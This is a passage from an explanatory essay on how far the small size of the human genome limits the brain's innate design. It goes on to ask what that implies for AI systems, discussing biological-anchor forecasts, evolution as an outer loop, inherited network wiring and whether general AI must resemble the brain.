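The "reading machinery" is whatever the computer needs to do what cells do with DNA, including the relevant physics. The small number *c* covers the code that joins the parts together. The inequality holds because combining the three descriptions would give a program that simulates development and outputs the design, and the design's shortest description cannot be longer than that program. The number of steps in development and the number of cells that interact do not affect this limit.

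The neuroscientists Rodney Douglas and Kevan Martin argued that nothing can be more complex than the program and data that produce it, citing the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's work on description length. Their argument appears in their contribution to DeFelipe, Douglas and colleagues (2016), *Comments and General Discussion on "The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity and Size"*. They estimated that recording every synapse in one human brain every day of its life would take about 10²² bytes, but an embryo has only about one gigabyte of genetic information. They concluded that the brain's true complexity must be many orders of magnitude below 10²² bytes.

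This goes too far for an adult brain. The "data" in Chaitin's principle include a lifetime of experience and every chance event that affected a synapse, and a daily record of synapses would reflect both. The argument does support their advice to look for the rules by which the cortex builds itself before trying to map every connection.

The genome's term in the inequality can be smaller than the compressed size of anyone's DNA, because any sequence that produced the same design would work. Suppose one sequence in 2ⁿ works. A short program can generate a long list of random-looking sequences, and a working one will probably appear around position 2ⁿ. Specifying that position takes about *n* bits, which is the functional information. So the 32 to 83 megabytes of functional DNA are a better basis for the limit than the 539-megabyte file.

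The limit affects wiring however complicated development is. In a discussion of *mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one contributor points out that every specific inborn connection has to take up some DNA, even if only part of one protein. Identifying two of the brain's 10¹¹ or so neurons takes about 74 bits. At that rate, 32 megabytes could list about 3.5 million arbitrary connections, or one in every 30 million in the brain. The rest must follow from rules, chance or experience.

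The limit is much looser for connections between types of neurons. A table recording whether each of 5,000 types connects to each of the others would take only about 3 megabytes. The genome could therefore contain a lot of arbitrary detail about which types connect, so its size alone does not show that the brain's design is simple or elegant.

### Why the machine matters

Description lengths on two general-purpose machines differ by at most the size of a translator between them, so for machines A and B:

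*K*ₐ(*x*) ≤ *K*ᵦ(*x*) + *c*ₐᵦ

Here *c*ₐᵦ, often called the machine-dependent constant, is the size of a translator that lets machine A run programs written for B. If a design takes 50 megabytes on B and the translator takes 10, the design takes at most 60 on A. If the translator takes 10 gigabytes, we can infer almost nothing about the design's size on A from its size on B.

A tiny genome could produce a brain with an enormously complex design if the fertilised egg already contained most of the information. In an extreme case, a decoder could store a complete wiring diagram of a finished brain and print it on reading a single 1. The brain's description length relative to this decoder would be one bit, but only because the decoder contains hundreds of terabytes of data.

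Cells contain a lot of structure, but there is good evidence that most of it is not specific to the human brain. Much of the machinery that reads DNA is similar in humans and yeast, which has no brain. In the HARE5 experiment, mouse cells given a stretch of human regulatory DNA produced more neurons, so the difference came from the DNA and not from the machinery that reads it.

Translating from cells to computers is also difficult because a program would have to simulate the chemistry that happens naturally in a cell. A program that simulated every molecule in an embryo could be fairly short, since the basic equations of physics are short, but no computer could run it. A faster simulation would need approximations for protein folding, diffusion, cell movement and much else, and each would add code. The resulting program could easily be longer than the functional part of the genome.

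*Complexity of Intelligence* (2010), a blog post from the time of the dispute, argues that AI researchers can mostly avoid this problem, because a program that only matches the brain's abilities doesn't have to simulate cells. Simulating a brain may take far more than 50 megabytes, but the number of bits needed for an intelligent program depends on what fraction of all programs are intelligent. If one program in 2ⁿ is, then about *n* bits are enough to specify one. Fifty megabytes should then be enough on a computer too, unless intelligence is much more common among the things DNA can build than among computer programs.

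According to the post, DNA is specially suited to some tasks, such as folding proteins and copying cells, because chemistry performs them directly. The post argues that there is no reason for this to extend to intelligence, which is neither a simple side effect of how cells work nor something they need to survive. This argument is plausible but not a proof. Physics does give neurons some useful operations, such as adding up many signals at once, but a computer can add numbers with a single instruction. The 50-megabyte figure would be seriously misleading only if the cell supplied something important to intelligence that takes a very long program to imitate, and nobody has identified such a thing.

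### What an embryo inherits besides DNA

A fertilised egg contains proteins, RNA and internal structures as well as a genome. Eggs vary and still develop normally, so only their typical state matters, and describing that takes far less data than listing the position of every molecule. As a rough guide, giving the amounts of 20,000 proteins in each of ten parts of the cell, using ten bits for each amount, would take 2 million bits, or 250 kilobytes. Mitochondria, the structures that supply the cell with energy, have their own DNA of about 16,600 letters, which adds about 4 kilobytes.

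Much of even this small total is not really additional, because the previous generation's genome directed the production of the egg's proteins, as Mitchell and Cheney (2024) note in *The Genomic Code*. The mother's genome is nearly the same as the child's, so describing both takes only a few megabytes more than describing one. The egg she grew from was in turn produced under an earlier genome. This argument doesn't cover a structure that passed directly from egg to egg without DNA determining its form, but such a structure would matter here only if it carried a lot of detail about the brain.

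The epigenome is the set of chemical marks on DNA and its packaging proteins that affect which genes a cell can use. The best-known mark, a methyl group, can attach at about 28 million sites in the human genome. At one bit per site, these marks could hold 3.5 megabytes of information. That is a high estimate, because the embryo erases most of them in its first days and the DNA sequence strongly influences where new ones form. Marks on the packaging proteins could add more. Mitchell and Cheney attribute the marks on egg and sperm DNA to the parents' genomes, as they do the egg's proteins.

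An embryo cannot develop without the warmth, nutrients, oxygen and hormones that the womb supplies, and the difference in birth weight between identical twins shows that conditions in the womb affect the brain. But an embryo can need these things without getting its design from them, just as a seed needs water even though water does not determine the shape of the leaves. The womb is also part of the mother's body, so a description of how the womb develops would again start mainly from a human genome.

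### Physics, chance and the environment

Mitchell and Cheney stress that the genome does not have to specify how proteins fold, membranes stretch or cells stick together, because physics determines that. It only has to specify the conditions under which these things happen. This saves DNA, but it is hard to see how physics could contain much of the brain's design, since its laws are the same for yeast, lobsters and people. A reliable developmental process also cannot depend on the thousandth digit of a physical constant, because cells are warm and their molecules constantly collide at random. So even if the constants have endless digits, which could in principle hold any amount of information, development could not use the information in the later digits.

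Describing a particular brain takes far more information than describing its design, because the description has to include the results of chance. Recording the random connections of 50 billion granule cells in the cerebellum, at 22 bits per cell, would take roughly 140 gigabytes, while the instruction to connect at random takes one line. Myers argued that each pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory type in the cortex, is "as unique as a snowflake", and that the genome does not specify the differences. This is probably true, but the design does not have to specify those differences either if many other arrangements would work equally well.

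A dependable environment complicates the argument that genome size limits the brain's design, because evolution can leave something out of the genome if every normal environment supplies it. For example, natural scenes are full of edges, so a visual system that learns from them doesn't need edge detectors specified in the genome. Some birds learn their song from older birds, so the song can pass from generation to generation without being in the DNA. Human culture passes on far more information this way, and a child who grew up without any language would lack much of what people call intelligence.

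The genome's size limits the brain's innate design, whatever the environment, but not what the brain learns. It therefore cannot limit everything needed for a capable adult. A complete account must also include the part of the environment common to every successful upbringing. This part is surely smaller than everything a person experiences, since children can learn any human language and grow up in very different places, but nobody has a good estimate of its size.

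### Blueprint, algorithm or generative model

In *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (Quanta Magazine, June 2026), the science writer Philip Ball argues that the genome is not a blueprint or an algorithm. In bacteria, a transcription factor usually fits its own site on the DNA, roughly as a key fits a lock. Human transcription factors are less selective. They tend to work in groups, and the same one may activate a gene in one cell type and suppress it in another.

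A gene may respond to many enhancers, and each enhancer may affect many genes, sometimes from millions of DNA letters away. A protein motor called cohesin brings enhancers and genes together by pulling the DNA into loops. The loops keep changing, so even two skin cells never regulate their genes in quite the same way. After a cell copies a gene into RNA, it can still destroy the copy or edit it to make a different protein. Ball concludes that the genome does not behave like a program that produces the same outcome in every situation.

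That is a good reason not to expect anyone to read the brain's design directly from DNA, but a weaker reason to reject the size limit. A computer program can respond to inputs, use random numbers and change its own settings, and still have a definite length. Similarly, an enhancer that acts on ten genes in six cell types still holds at most two bits per letter of DNA. Of the mechanisms Ball describes, only epigenetic marks and signals from the environment could bring in information that is not in the DNA, and the inequality has to account for both anyway.

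Mitchell, a neurogeneticist, and Cheney, a computer scientist, also reject the comparison of the genome to a blueprint, because parts of the genome do not correspond to parts of the body. They object to "program" because it suggests explicit instructions that run in a fixed order. They consider a recipe closer, since a baker relies on chemistry and never makes exactly the same cake twice, but too vague to build a theory on.

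Mitchell and Cheney instead treat the genome as a compressed generative model, by analogy with a neural network called a variational autoencoder. One half of this network, the encoder, compresses an image into a short list of numbers. The other half, the decoder, turns the numbers back into an image. After training on pictures of horses, the decoder can turn new lists of numbers into new pictures of horses. Mitchell and Cheney compare evolution to the encoder, DNA to the compressed numbers and development to the decoder. No single number represents a leg or a tail, just as most genes do not represent one part of the body.

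The analogy also explains how breeders can change one trait without changing the others, even though most genetic variants affect several traits. In some networks that generate faces, adjusting a particular combination of numbers changes a face's apparent age and leaves its other features alone. Combinations of genetic variants might work similarly.

Taken literally, though, the comparison would undermine the size limit. Most of the information in a trained autoencoder is in the decoder's weights, and a short list of numbers produces a horse only because the decoder has already learned what horses look like. This is nearly the same as the decoder with a finished brain in its memory. Mitchell and Cheney point out that an embryo, unlike an autoencoder, has to build its own decoder as it grows. The genome codes for the proteins that read it, and each new cell type changes which parts of the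 DNA are in use. They suggest that one could also regard the genome and the fertilised egg together as the generative model, with the genome as the compressed part.

This version fits well with the inequality, which counts the egg separately. It is still an analogy and does not measure how much information the egg contributes. Its main advantage over Ball's account is that it is compatible with all the complexity of gene regulation and can still explain how a small genome produces a large, reliable structure.

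### Short programs that are hard to find

Kurzweil's opponents had a better case against the further idea that a short description makes the brain easy to understand. Very short programs can behave in ways that are extremely hard to predict. The standard example is the busy beaver, a program for a Turing machine, which is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. At each step, a table determines what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next, based on the current symbol and its internal state. A busy beaver runs the longest of all the machines with the same number of states that start on a blank tape and eventually stop.

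The rule table of a Turing machine with five states and two symbols has ten entries. Each entry specifies one of two symbols, one of two directions, and either one of five states or a stop, which makes 24 options, so the whole table takes about 46 bits, or less than six bytes. The five-state busy beaver runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops. Researchers found it in 1989, but the proof that no other five-state machine runs longer before stopping came only in 2024.

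A sixth state brings the table to about 58 bits. The longest-running six-state machine found so far stops after a number of steps far too large to write out. Even writing it as a tower of powers (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) would take more levels than there are atoms in the observable universe.

These machines separate several things that people tend to run together:

- **Finding a short program.** There are about 63 trillion five-state tables, and hardly any of them behave like the busy beaver. The number of possible 25-megabyte programs is 2 to the power of 200 million. Evolution never searched them all, because it could improve designs that already worked, but it still took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to human brains.
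- **Understanding it.** A person can read all ten entries of the table in a minute and have no idea what the machine will do.
- **Running it.** Description length ignores time, so a program can be very short and still take longer than the age of the universe to finish.

Myers's "seed" argument also fails for busy beavers, because their millions of steps add no information to the 46-bit table and a simulator. The steps do add computation, which would otherwise have to be done another way.

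The brain is unlikely to be as hard to understand as a busy beaver. Evolution favours designs that still work after small changes, and researchers can understand most of the developmental mechanisms they have found, such as gradients, one at a time. But this evidence comes from biology, not from the size of the genome. Myers was therefore right to complain that Kurzweil needed separate support for his forecast that people would understand the brain's basic principles by about 2030. Myers was also right that Kurzweil had given no measure of how much neuroscientists already knew.

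### What AI can predict from DNA

In 2010, Myers himself predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to enter an unknown protein sequence into a computer and get a complete description of the protein's functions. He was right, but AI models can now predict much more from a protein's sequence than he seems to have expected.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome predicts how cells will use a stretch of DNA a million letters long. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (2026) reports that its predictions cover gene activity, the attachment of transcription factors, the folding of DNA and the editing of RNA, in some cases letter by letter. AlphaGenome did at least as well as the best other model in 25 of 26 tests of predicting how changes to the DNA affect these processes. In September 2026 the company released *AlphaGenome Atlas*, which lists the predicted molecular effects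 of 9 billion single-letter changes, nearly every one possible in the human genome.

The first AlphaGenome had trouble distinguishing closely related cell types. Wendy Bickmore, a genome biologist whom Ball interviewed, thought the model's biggest gap was the lack of data on the body's many cell types and how they change during development. Five months after Ball's article, the company announced a successor in Gayoso, Latysheva and colleagues (2026), *AlphaGenome 2*. It takes a cell type or cell state as input along with the DNA. In *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*, Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues describe training it on atlases of single cells from humans and mice; one stage used 107 million human cell profiles. When set so that 90 percent of its identifications were correct, it found twice as many of the variants that alter gene activity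 in particular cell types as earlier models did. It can also make predictions for a cell state absent from its training data, if given a measurement of which genes are active in that state.

Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute in California, learned from DNA sequences from every domain of life, much as a language model learns from text. According to the institute's *Evo 2: One Year Later*, the model has learned to recognise features such as the sites where transcription factors attach, and it can help to identify mutations that cause disease. Researchers also used it to design 285 genomes for a virus that infects bacteria, and 16 of them worked. They also designed DNA to be open to proteins in some places and tightly packed in others, and in mouse stem cells the result closely matched the design. Designing differences between cell types was harder, and only 4 of 24 designs made the DNA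 more than twice as accessible in one human cell line as in another.

These results weaken the claim that gene regulation is too dependent on context for a computer to predict, but they are still far from deriving a brain from a genome. The virus has 11 genes, compared with about 20,000 in humans. AlphaGenome 2 also requires the cell type as an input. In an embryo, a cell's type results from its earlier gene activity and from signals from neighbouring cells. A simulation of brain development would have to predict each cell's state from the preceding states, for billions of interacting cells, and neither AlphaGenome 2 nor Evo 2 does this.

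## What the genome corresponds to in an AI system

Fifty megabytes is a very large amount of computer code but very little data for a neural network, so the implications of the genome's size for AI depend on which part of an AI system the genome resembles. The genome could correspond to the source code, the architecture and training settings, the initial weights, or the trained weights.

### Code, settings and weights

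A program that trains a language model can be very short. Andrej Karpathy's llm.c, from 2024, trains a small version of GPT-2 with about 1,000 lines of code. The weights of a large model take up far more space. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025 for anyone to download, has about a trillion weights, most of them stored in one byte each.

| Item | Approximate size | Calculation |
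|---|---|---|
| Program that trains a small language model (llm.c) | 40 kilobytes | 1,000 lines of 40 characters |
| Functional DNA in the human genome | 32–83 megabytes | Constrained positions at one or two bits each |
| Whole human genome | 775 megabytes | 3.1 billion base pairs at two bits each |
| Weights of Kimi K2 | 1 terabyte | 1 trillion weights at one byte each |
| Strengths of the synapses in an adult neocortex | 150 terabytes | 150 trillion synapses at a guess of one byte each |

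The functional DNA is 64 megabytes, 1,600 times the size of the program, and the weights of Kimi K2 are 16,000 times the size of the functional DNA. We can't tell from these sizes whether the genome is more like the program or the weights, because changing a few characters in a program can make the network it trains a hundred times larger. The function and origin of each part matter more than its size.

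Byrnes compares the genome to source code in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). In his example of an AI that learns to play Pac-Man, the genome corresponds to the code that trains and runs the player, a lifetime of learning corresponds to the training, and an adult's way of thinking corresponds to the trained player. The comparison fits well because the code, like the genome, exists before any learning and contains a learning rule but not what the learner will discover. Both also need a machine to read them. Most training programs rely on PyTorch, a software library of more than 200 megabytes. The training program llm.c doesn't, but it still needs a compiler and an operating system.

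The genome is only partly comparable to a training program, which runs on a chip that already exists. The genome has to build the brain and a body to keep it alive. It also specifies circuits that work with little or no learning, such as the one that makes a mouse run from a bird. Training programs usually contain nothing like these circuits. The brain could therefore need far more than 40 kilobytes of DNA even if its learning rule were no more complicated than the one in llm.c.

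In the interview with Marblestone, Patel mentions an earlier proposal that evolution found the brain's training settings, or hyperparameters. Some genes act like settings, such as those that control how many times progenitor cells divide. But a language model's hyperparameters fit in a few kilobytes and have no effect without the code that uses them. Hyperparameters correspond better to the difference between a chimpanzee's cortex and a human's than to everything the genome specifies about either.

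The genome is closer to the code that sets a neural network's initial weights than to the weights themselves. The initial weights resemble a newborn's synapses, since both exist before most of the learning. Most networks start with random weights, which a program can reproduce from a single number called a seed. A newborn's wiring is much more orderly, but the genome holds only rules for producing it.

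Trained weights, like a genome, pass on the results of a very long search, but the two differ in what they contain. A language model's weights hold the vocabulary of many languages and a vast number of facts, all of which a child would have to learn. Byrnes argues that people learn almost all their knowledge within their lifetimes, because the genome is under a gigabyte and the neocortex has more than 100 trillion synapses. After a reader objected, he conceded that a synapse count does not measure information, since 100 trillion synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store none. He still thinks the conclusion holds. It doesn't really need the count, because the language people speak depends on where they grow up rather than on their DNA.

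### The genome anchor

In 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy asked one of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive (Scott Alexander, *Biological Anchors*, 2022). In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI, which would speed up economic growth about tenfold. She used several biological quantities as reference points, or anchors, including the size of the genome.

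The genome anchor assumes that a transformative model would need one parameter, or weight, for each byte of the genome's 750 megabytes, or 750 million in all. The reasoning is that evolution searched only through compact genomes that build large brains, rather than through every possible large brain, and that AI researchers might be able to do the same. The model would still need about ten times as much computation as Cotra thought a brain does. Her central estimate for the model was 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per subjective second, the time in which a model does what a person does in one second.

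Training would also have to develop some ability that evolution selected for, such as learning quickly from few examples. Cotra assumed that one test of such an ability would last between one and 32 subjective years, and that the number of tests would grow with the number of parameters as it does in existing networks. Her median estimate was 3 × 10³³ operations, which works out roughly as follows:

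10¹⁶ operations per second × 1.7 × 10⁸ seconds per test × 1.8 × 10⁹ tests ≈ 3 × 10³³ operations

That is two or three tests per parameter, each lasting more than five years. For an ordinary neural network with about 300 trillion parameters and similarly long tests, her median was 10³⁸ operations, about 30,000 times as many.

Cotra gave the anchors a combined weight of 90 percent, according to the research group Epoch AI, and left 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were too low. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, reports that 65 percent went to the anchors that assume ordinary neural networks. The genome anchor therefore shared the remaining 25 percent with two others, which used the computation in one human lifetime and in all of animal evolution.

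The genome anchor can be interpreted in two ways, and Cotra doubted both. The first is that researchers would soon design a network with only 750 million parameters that did more computing than a brain. She was quite sceptical of this, because designing such a network would be closer to ordinary programming than to machine learning and might require researchers to understand how the genome builds a brain. Nobody knew whether standard training methods could search through such designs. The second is that the network would be an ordinary one and the genome only indicates how many of its training examples have to last for years. Cotra found this more plausible but was still somewhat sceptical.

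Part of her evidence came from mice, whose genome is about as large as the human one. She had suggested that a network at least a tenth the size of a mouse brain might learn new video games as well as a person. If the genome anchor were right, training such a network would have cost only about $2.25 million in 2020, but attempts to build networks that learned this quickly had failed. That evidence is now out of date, because language models can learn unfamiliar puzzles from a few examples. But the leading models have far more than 750 million weights, so their success does not support the genome anchor either.

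The conversion from bytes to parameters is also arbitrary, since counting bits would give eight times as many parameters. Cotra noted that a more careful estimate would count only the part of the genome that matters for brain development. Using 64 megabytes of functional DNA would reduce the parameter count about 12-fold. She assumed that the number of tests grows with roughly the 0.8th power of the parameter count, so the computation would fall about sevenfold.

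Even a sevenfold error matters little compared with the pace of AI progress. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander says the forecast put AGI about 20 years too late, in the 2050s, mainly because Cotra underestimated how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed for training. She expected the effective computation behind the largest models, which counts both hardware and algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. From a starting point of 10²³ operations in 2020, reaching the genome anchor's median would take 19 years at the slower rate and ten at the faster one. At the faster rate, counting only functional DNA brings the date forward by about ten months.

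Alexander also thinks the choice of anchors made little difference, because the highest and lowest cancel out. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had rejected the whole method, partly because he distrusted the anchors and partly because he expected new techniques to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander replies that progress has mostly followed existing trends. His critics answer that a method isn't sound just because its extreme estimates cancel out. They also argue that letting models compute for longer before they answer is the kind of new technique Yudkowsky had in mind, but Alexander considers its effect too small to explain the forecast's error. The critics' point about method applies to the genome anchor, since there is no particular reason for a byte of DNA to correspond to one parameter.

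### Evolution as pretraining or as an outer loop

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. If evolution resembles pretraining, a newborn is roughly like a pretrained model and has already learned a great deal. Patel finds this hard to reconcile with how little information the genome carries. Kimi K2's weights take up a terabyte, while a parent passes on at most 775 megabytes of DNA. One answer is Marblestone's theory of rewards, in which the learning parts of the brain are largely untrained at birth.

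The genome's small size fits better with the idea of evolution as an outer loop, a search that designs a learner, which then learns on its own. Some people expect AGI to arise the same way, with training as the outer loop and a learning algorithm that nobody designed forming inside the network. Byrnes agrees that evolution designed the brain this way, but he doesn't expect people to build AGI that way.

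One of Byrnes's arguments is historical. Engineers developed flying machines by studying birds and experimenting with wings rather than by simulating evolution. People also wrote all the well-known learning algorithms themselves, using automated search at most to adjust the settings. Byrnes thinks this makes sense because automated search works best for programs that are very complicated but take little compute to run, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run, and he believes their principles are simple.

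If every candidate has to learn about the world from scratch, a single trial could take weeks or months, which limits how many trials a search can run. A few dozen might be enough to adjust some settings, but not to invent a learning algorithm. The candidates could start with knowledge instead, as GPT-3 did, but then a system that already contains the answers scores as well as one that can learn them, so the search doesn't select for learning. Evolution avoided this problem because the genome is too small to hold an adult's knowledge. Byrnes adds that an algorithm formed inside a neural network would probably run much more slowly than ordinary code for the same job, because the network would have to carry out every step using its architecture's operations, mostly matrix multiplication.

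*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* concedes that the case is weakest against a system that starts with knowledge and can also keep learning by itself. Language models have since moved in that direction. They can pick up a new notation or set of rules from a prompt without changing their weights, and they can write notes for later use. Byrnes doubted that this could go very far. Someone learning to repair bicycles, for example, forms thousands of linked ideas, and Byrnes thinks a notebook cannot organise them well enough to use. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so this kind of learning goes further than he expected. It is less clear whether it could replace years of study.

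Quintin Pope criticises another use of the analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Human culture advanced far faster than evolution could change the genome, and some people infer that a learner inside an AI will similarly outpace the training that created it. The genomic bottleneck is a good reason to doubt this. What people learn does not enter their DNA, so before there was much culture, each generation had to start almost from nothing. Training a network doesn't have this limitation, because each step builds on the weights from the previous one.

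### Inheriting wiring or an aptitude for learning

Kotar and Tuckute (2025), in *Model Connectomes*, tested whether a language model learns better from a child-sized amount of text if it inherits a wiring diagram. They produced the diagram as follows:

1. Train a model with 124 million weights on a collection of about 3 billion words.
2. Remove the 20 percent of weights closest to zero.
3. Reset each remaining weight to +0.02 or −0.02, keeping only its sign.
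4. Train the model again from this starting point, and repeat for six generations, until a quarter of the connections remain.

The resulting "model connectome" records only which connections exist and whether each starts out positive or negative. Kotar and Tuckute used it as the starting point for a new model, which they trained on a different collection of 100 million tokens (words or parts of words), or about 75 million words, roughly what a child hears by age ten. One control model had the same number of connections, but with random positions and signs. Another had all 124 million connections and ordinary random weights.

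After training on the same small collection, the model with the inherited connectome predicted text better than the full control model, although it had only a quarter as many weights. The model with random connections did worst, so the benefit came from which connections remained, not from having fewer of them. The model with the inherited connectome also scored higher on two standard tests, one of everyday common sense and one of general knowledge and reasoning. The researchers then started from a larger model and kept 109 million of its 417 million weights. After training on the small collection, it performed about as well as an ordinary 124-million-weight model trained on 40 times as much text.

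The model with the inherited connectome predicted the brain activity of people reading sentences with a correlation of 0.32, where the best possible correlation was about 0.56. It did better than the model with random connections but only about as well as the full model, so this is weak evidence that inherited wiring made the model more like a brain.

The connectome requires much more information per connection than a genome could supply. Recording which quarter of 124 million connections to keep takes about 101 million bits, and recording their signs takes another 31 million. The total is about 16 megabytes, or more than four bits per connection kept. At this rate, a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses would need a genome of over 50 terabytes. The choice of connections and signs also comes from trained weights, so the new model inherits some of what earlier models learned from a much larger collection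 of text.

A 2026 experiment evolved neural networks that did not inherit what their parents had learned. In each generation, every network trained briefly on a task, and its score after training determined its chance of having offspring. The offspring inherited the parent's weights from before training, with small random changes. Evolution could therefore favour networks that learned well.

In one task, a network had to keep a pole upright by moving a platform. After 2,000 generations, the evolved network kept the pole up for an average of 5.3 time steps without further training, no better than an untrained network's 6.9. Ordinary training reached the maximum of 1,000 steps, as did an ordinary evolutionary search that selected networks for how well they balanced the pole without training. But the first evolved network pushed in the same direction as the successful networks, left or right,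 more often than expected by chance.

In the other task, networks learned facts such as that a canary can fly. After 4,000 generations of evolution, the networks answered no better before training, but they needed only 148 passes through the data to learn the facts, down from 1,597. Selection can therefore produce an aptitude for learning without much visible inborn skill. However, the networks evolved and trained on the same facts, so the aptitude may not extend to other subjects. With 100 networks and 100 passes per network in each generation, evolution would also take 40 million passes to save about 1,450. And because each network inherited a complete set of starting weights, the experiment had no genomic bottleneck.

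### Why people need less data

By the age of 12, a child has heard about 100 million words. Leading language models train on tens of trillions of tokens, more than 100,000 times as many. AlphaStar, an AI that reached the top rank in the video game StarCraft II, used about 18 years' worth of human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 13,300 years. People might learn from less data because they have a better learning algorithm or better priors, the assumptions and knowledge that a learner brings to a task.

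In a 2026 debate, supporters of the second explanation argued that much of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent years watching things move, whereas a network may start from random weights. In 2018 Dubey and colleagues showed how much such knowledge helps by changing a simple video game so that players could no longer easily recognise its objects. People took more than 20 minutes to finish the changed game, compared with less than two for the original. Similar changes to a smaller game mostly had little effect on an AI agent, which had no such knowledge to rely on.

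Supporters of this explanation also point out that children learn from more than words. By one estimate, the eyes send the brain about 300 terabytes of information in the first 12 years of life, compared with about 80 terabytes for the text that trains a large model. The brain's size may also help, because larger networks generally need fewer examples to reach the same performance. Supporters conclude that known methods could close most of the remaining gap, though this would usually require more computation.

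Most of the priors in this argument are learned rather than inherited. People who play a video game have already learned what keys and ladders are for, so the 2018 experiment is evidence that prior knowledge matters, but not that it comes from the genome.

Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare a teenager's driving practice with all of a self-driving car's training, but he argues that no known algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours after the equivalent of 18 years of reading, watching videos and exploring virtual worlds. If one could, he says, car companies would have used it. His opponent replies that such a model might be too large for a car's computer, and gives a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of an existing method could drive as well as a person after about two years of driving experience. Two years is about 17,500 hours, which is still far more than 30.

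Byrnes has a stronger reply to the argument about sensory data. He estimates that more than 99 percent of the sensory information reaching the brain is visual, yet people who are blind from birth, or both deaf and blind, are generally as intelligent as anyone else. The amount of sensory data therefore can't explain much of how people learn so efficiently.

A 2021 program provides more direct evidence for priors. Its designers built in general ideas about objects, physics, agents and goals, and it learned simple video games almost as efficiently as people do. Byrnes objects that the program did not use deep learning, so its success cannot explain why deep learning needs so much data. Still, it shows that the right assumptions can replace a great deal of experience, at least in simple games.

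Assumptions this general might well fit in a genome, but detailed knowledge of the world would not. Nobody has shown that these assumptions explain why people learn language so efficiently. The model connectome can't settle this, because it inherits far more information per connection than a brain could. A better test would limit what a language model inherits to a few millionths of the size of its weights, then measure how much text it needs to learn language.

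## Whether general AI needs a brain-like algorithm

People learn from far less data than AI models do, possibly because the brain has a better learning algorithm. If so, building AGI might require a brain-like algorithm, meaning a learning procedure that shares the brain's main data structures and learning rules, not just its abilities. The small size of the genome suggests that the brain's algorithm is short enough to find.

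### From a sufficient design to a necessary one

The argument from the genome to brain-like AGI has four steps:

1. The human brain is generally intelligent.
2. Its innate design is compact, because the genome that specifies it is small.
3. A compact design is therefore enough for general intelligence.
4. AGI must therefore use that design or one much like it.

The argument holds up fairly well until its conclusion. The genome does limit the brain's innate design, as long as the calculation includes what the egg and the cell contribute, and that design produces an intelligent adult after a normal upbringing. But this shows only that at least one compact design works. The conclusion is about every design that works. If *W* is the set of all designs that produce general intelligence, *b* is the brain's design and *L* is the limit on its description length *K*(*b*), the difference is:

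What the genome supports: *b* is in *W*, and *K*(*b*) ≤ *L*

What the conclusion requires: every member of *W* resembles *b*

Computer scientists have many algorithms for simpler tasks, such as sorting a list of numbers. Insertion sort takes one number at a time and puts it in its place among those already sorted. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half the same way and then merges them. Either program takes about ten lines of code. Someone who had seen only insertion sort could correctly infer that ten lines are enough, but would be wrong to infer that every sorting program must insert numbers one by one. Merge sort also needs far fewer comparisons on long lists. For a million numbers in random order, it makes about 20 million, while insertion sort makes about 250 billion.

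A computer could match everything a person can do and still work quite differently from a brain. In a footnote to *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen assumes that an intelligent computer must match or exceed human thinking, so he treats the search for a simple algorithm for intelligence as equivalent to the search for one that thinks "along essentially the same lines as the human brain". This slip from abilities to methods doesn't weaken his argument, which requires only one sufficient design, and he adds that other forms of intelligence may exist.

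### How little a size limit rules out

The conclusion would follow if very few compact designs produced general intelligence, because engineers looking for one would then end up with what evolution found. That premise needs its own evidence, because a size limit excludes very little.

Kurzweil's estimate of 25 megabytes for the brain's design allows 2 to the power of 200 million possible programs. That number has about 60 million digits and would fill 20,000 pages at 3,000 digits per page. A much tighter limit on size would hardly make the right program easier to find. Nielsen doubts that anyone will ever find a program for AI of a thousand lines or fewer. At ten bytes per line, there are 2 to the power of 80,000 possible thousand-line programs, a number with about 24,000 digits.

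These totals count strings of bits, not distinct designs. Nearly all the strings are gibberish, and many that work encode the same design. For example, if a design takes up only 24 of the 25 megabytes, the last megabyte can contain anything, which gives 2 to the power of 8 million versions of that design. So the count doesn't show that many kinds of AGI are possible, but anyone who thinks only one kind is possible needs a reason other than the size of the genome.

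### Whether brains and machines converge

The best evidence for convergence comes from comparing networks' representations, which are their patterns of activity in response to inputs such as pictures. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) describes how these representations become more similar as networks get larger and train on more data, even if their architectures and training objectives differ. The representations also come to resemble those in the visual cortex, although nobody trained the networks on brain data. Researchers who examined more than 200,000 dimensions of image representation found that the dimensions shared by many networks also best matched human brain scans.

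Similar representations can come from different algorithms. Two people can learn the same street plan, one by walking around the city and the other by studying aerial photographs. Their mental maps match because the streets are the same. Neural networks and brains may likewise develop similar representations because they have been exposed to the same kinds of objects.

Some neural networks resemble the visual cortex even before they are trained. In a 2025 study from Johns Hopkins University, *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*, Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner built dozens of untrained networks of three kinds: convolutional networks, transformers and fully connected networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. They tested how well each network's activity predicted the responses of human and monkey visual cortex to the same pictures. Adding units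 made little difference to the transformers and fully connected networks. It made the convolutional networks much better at predicting the cortical responses, and some rivalled networks trained on large collections of images.

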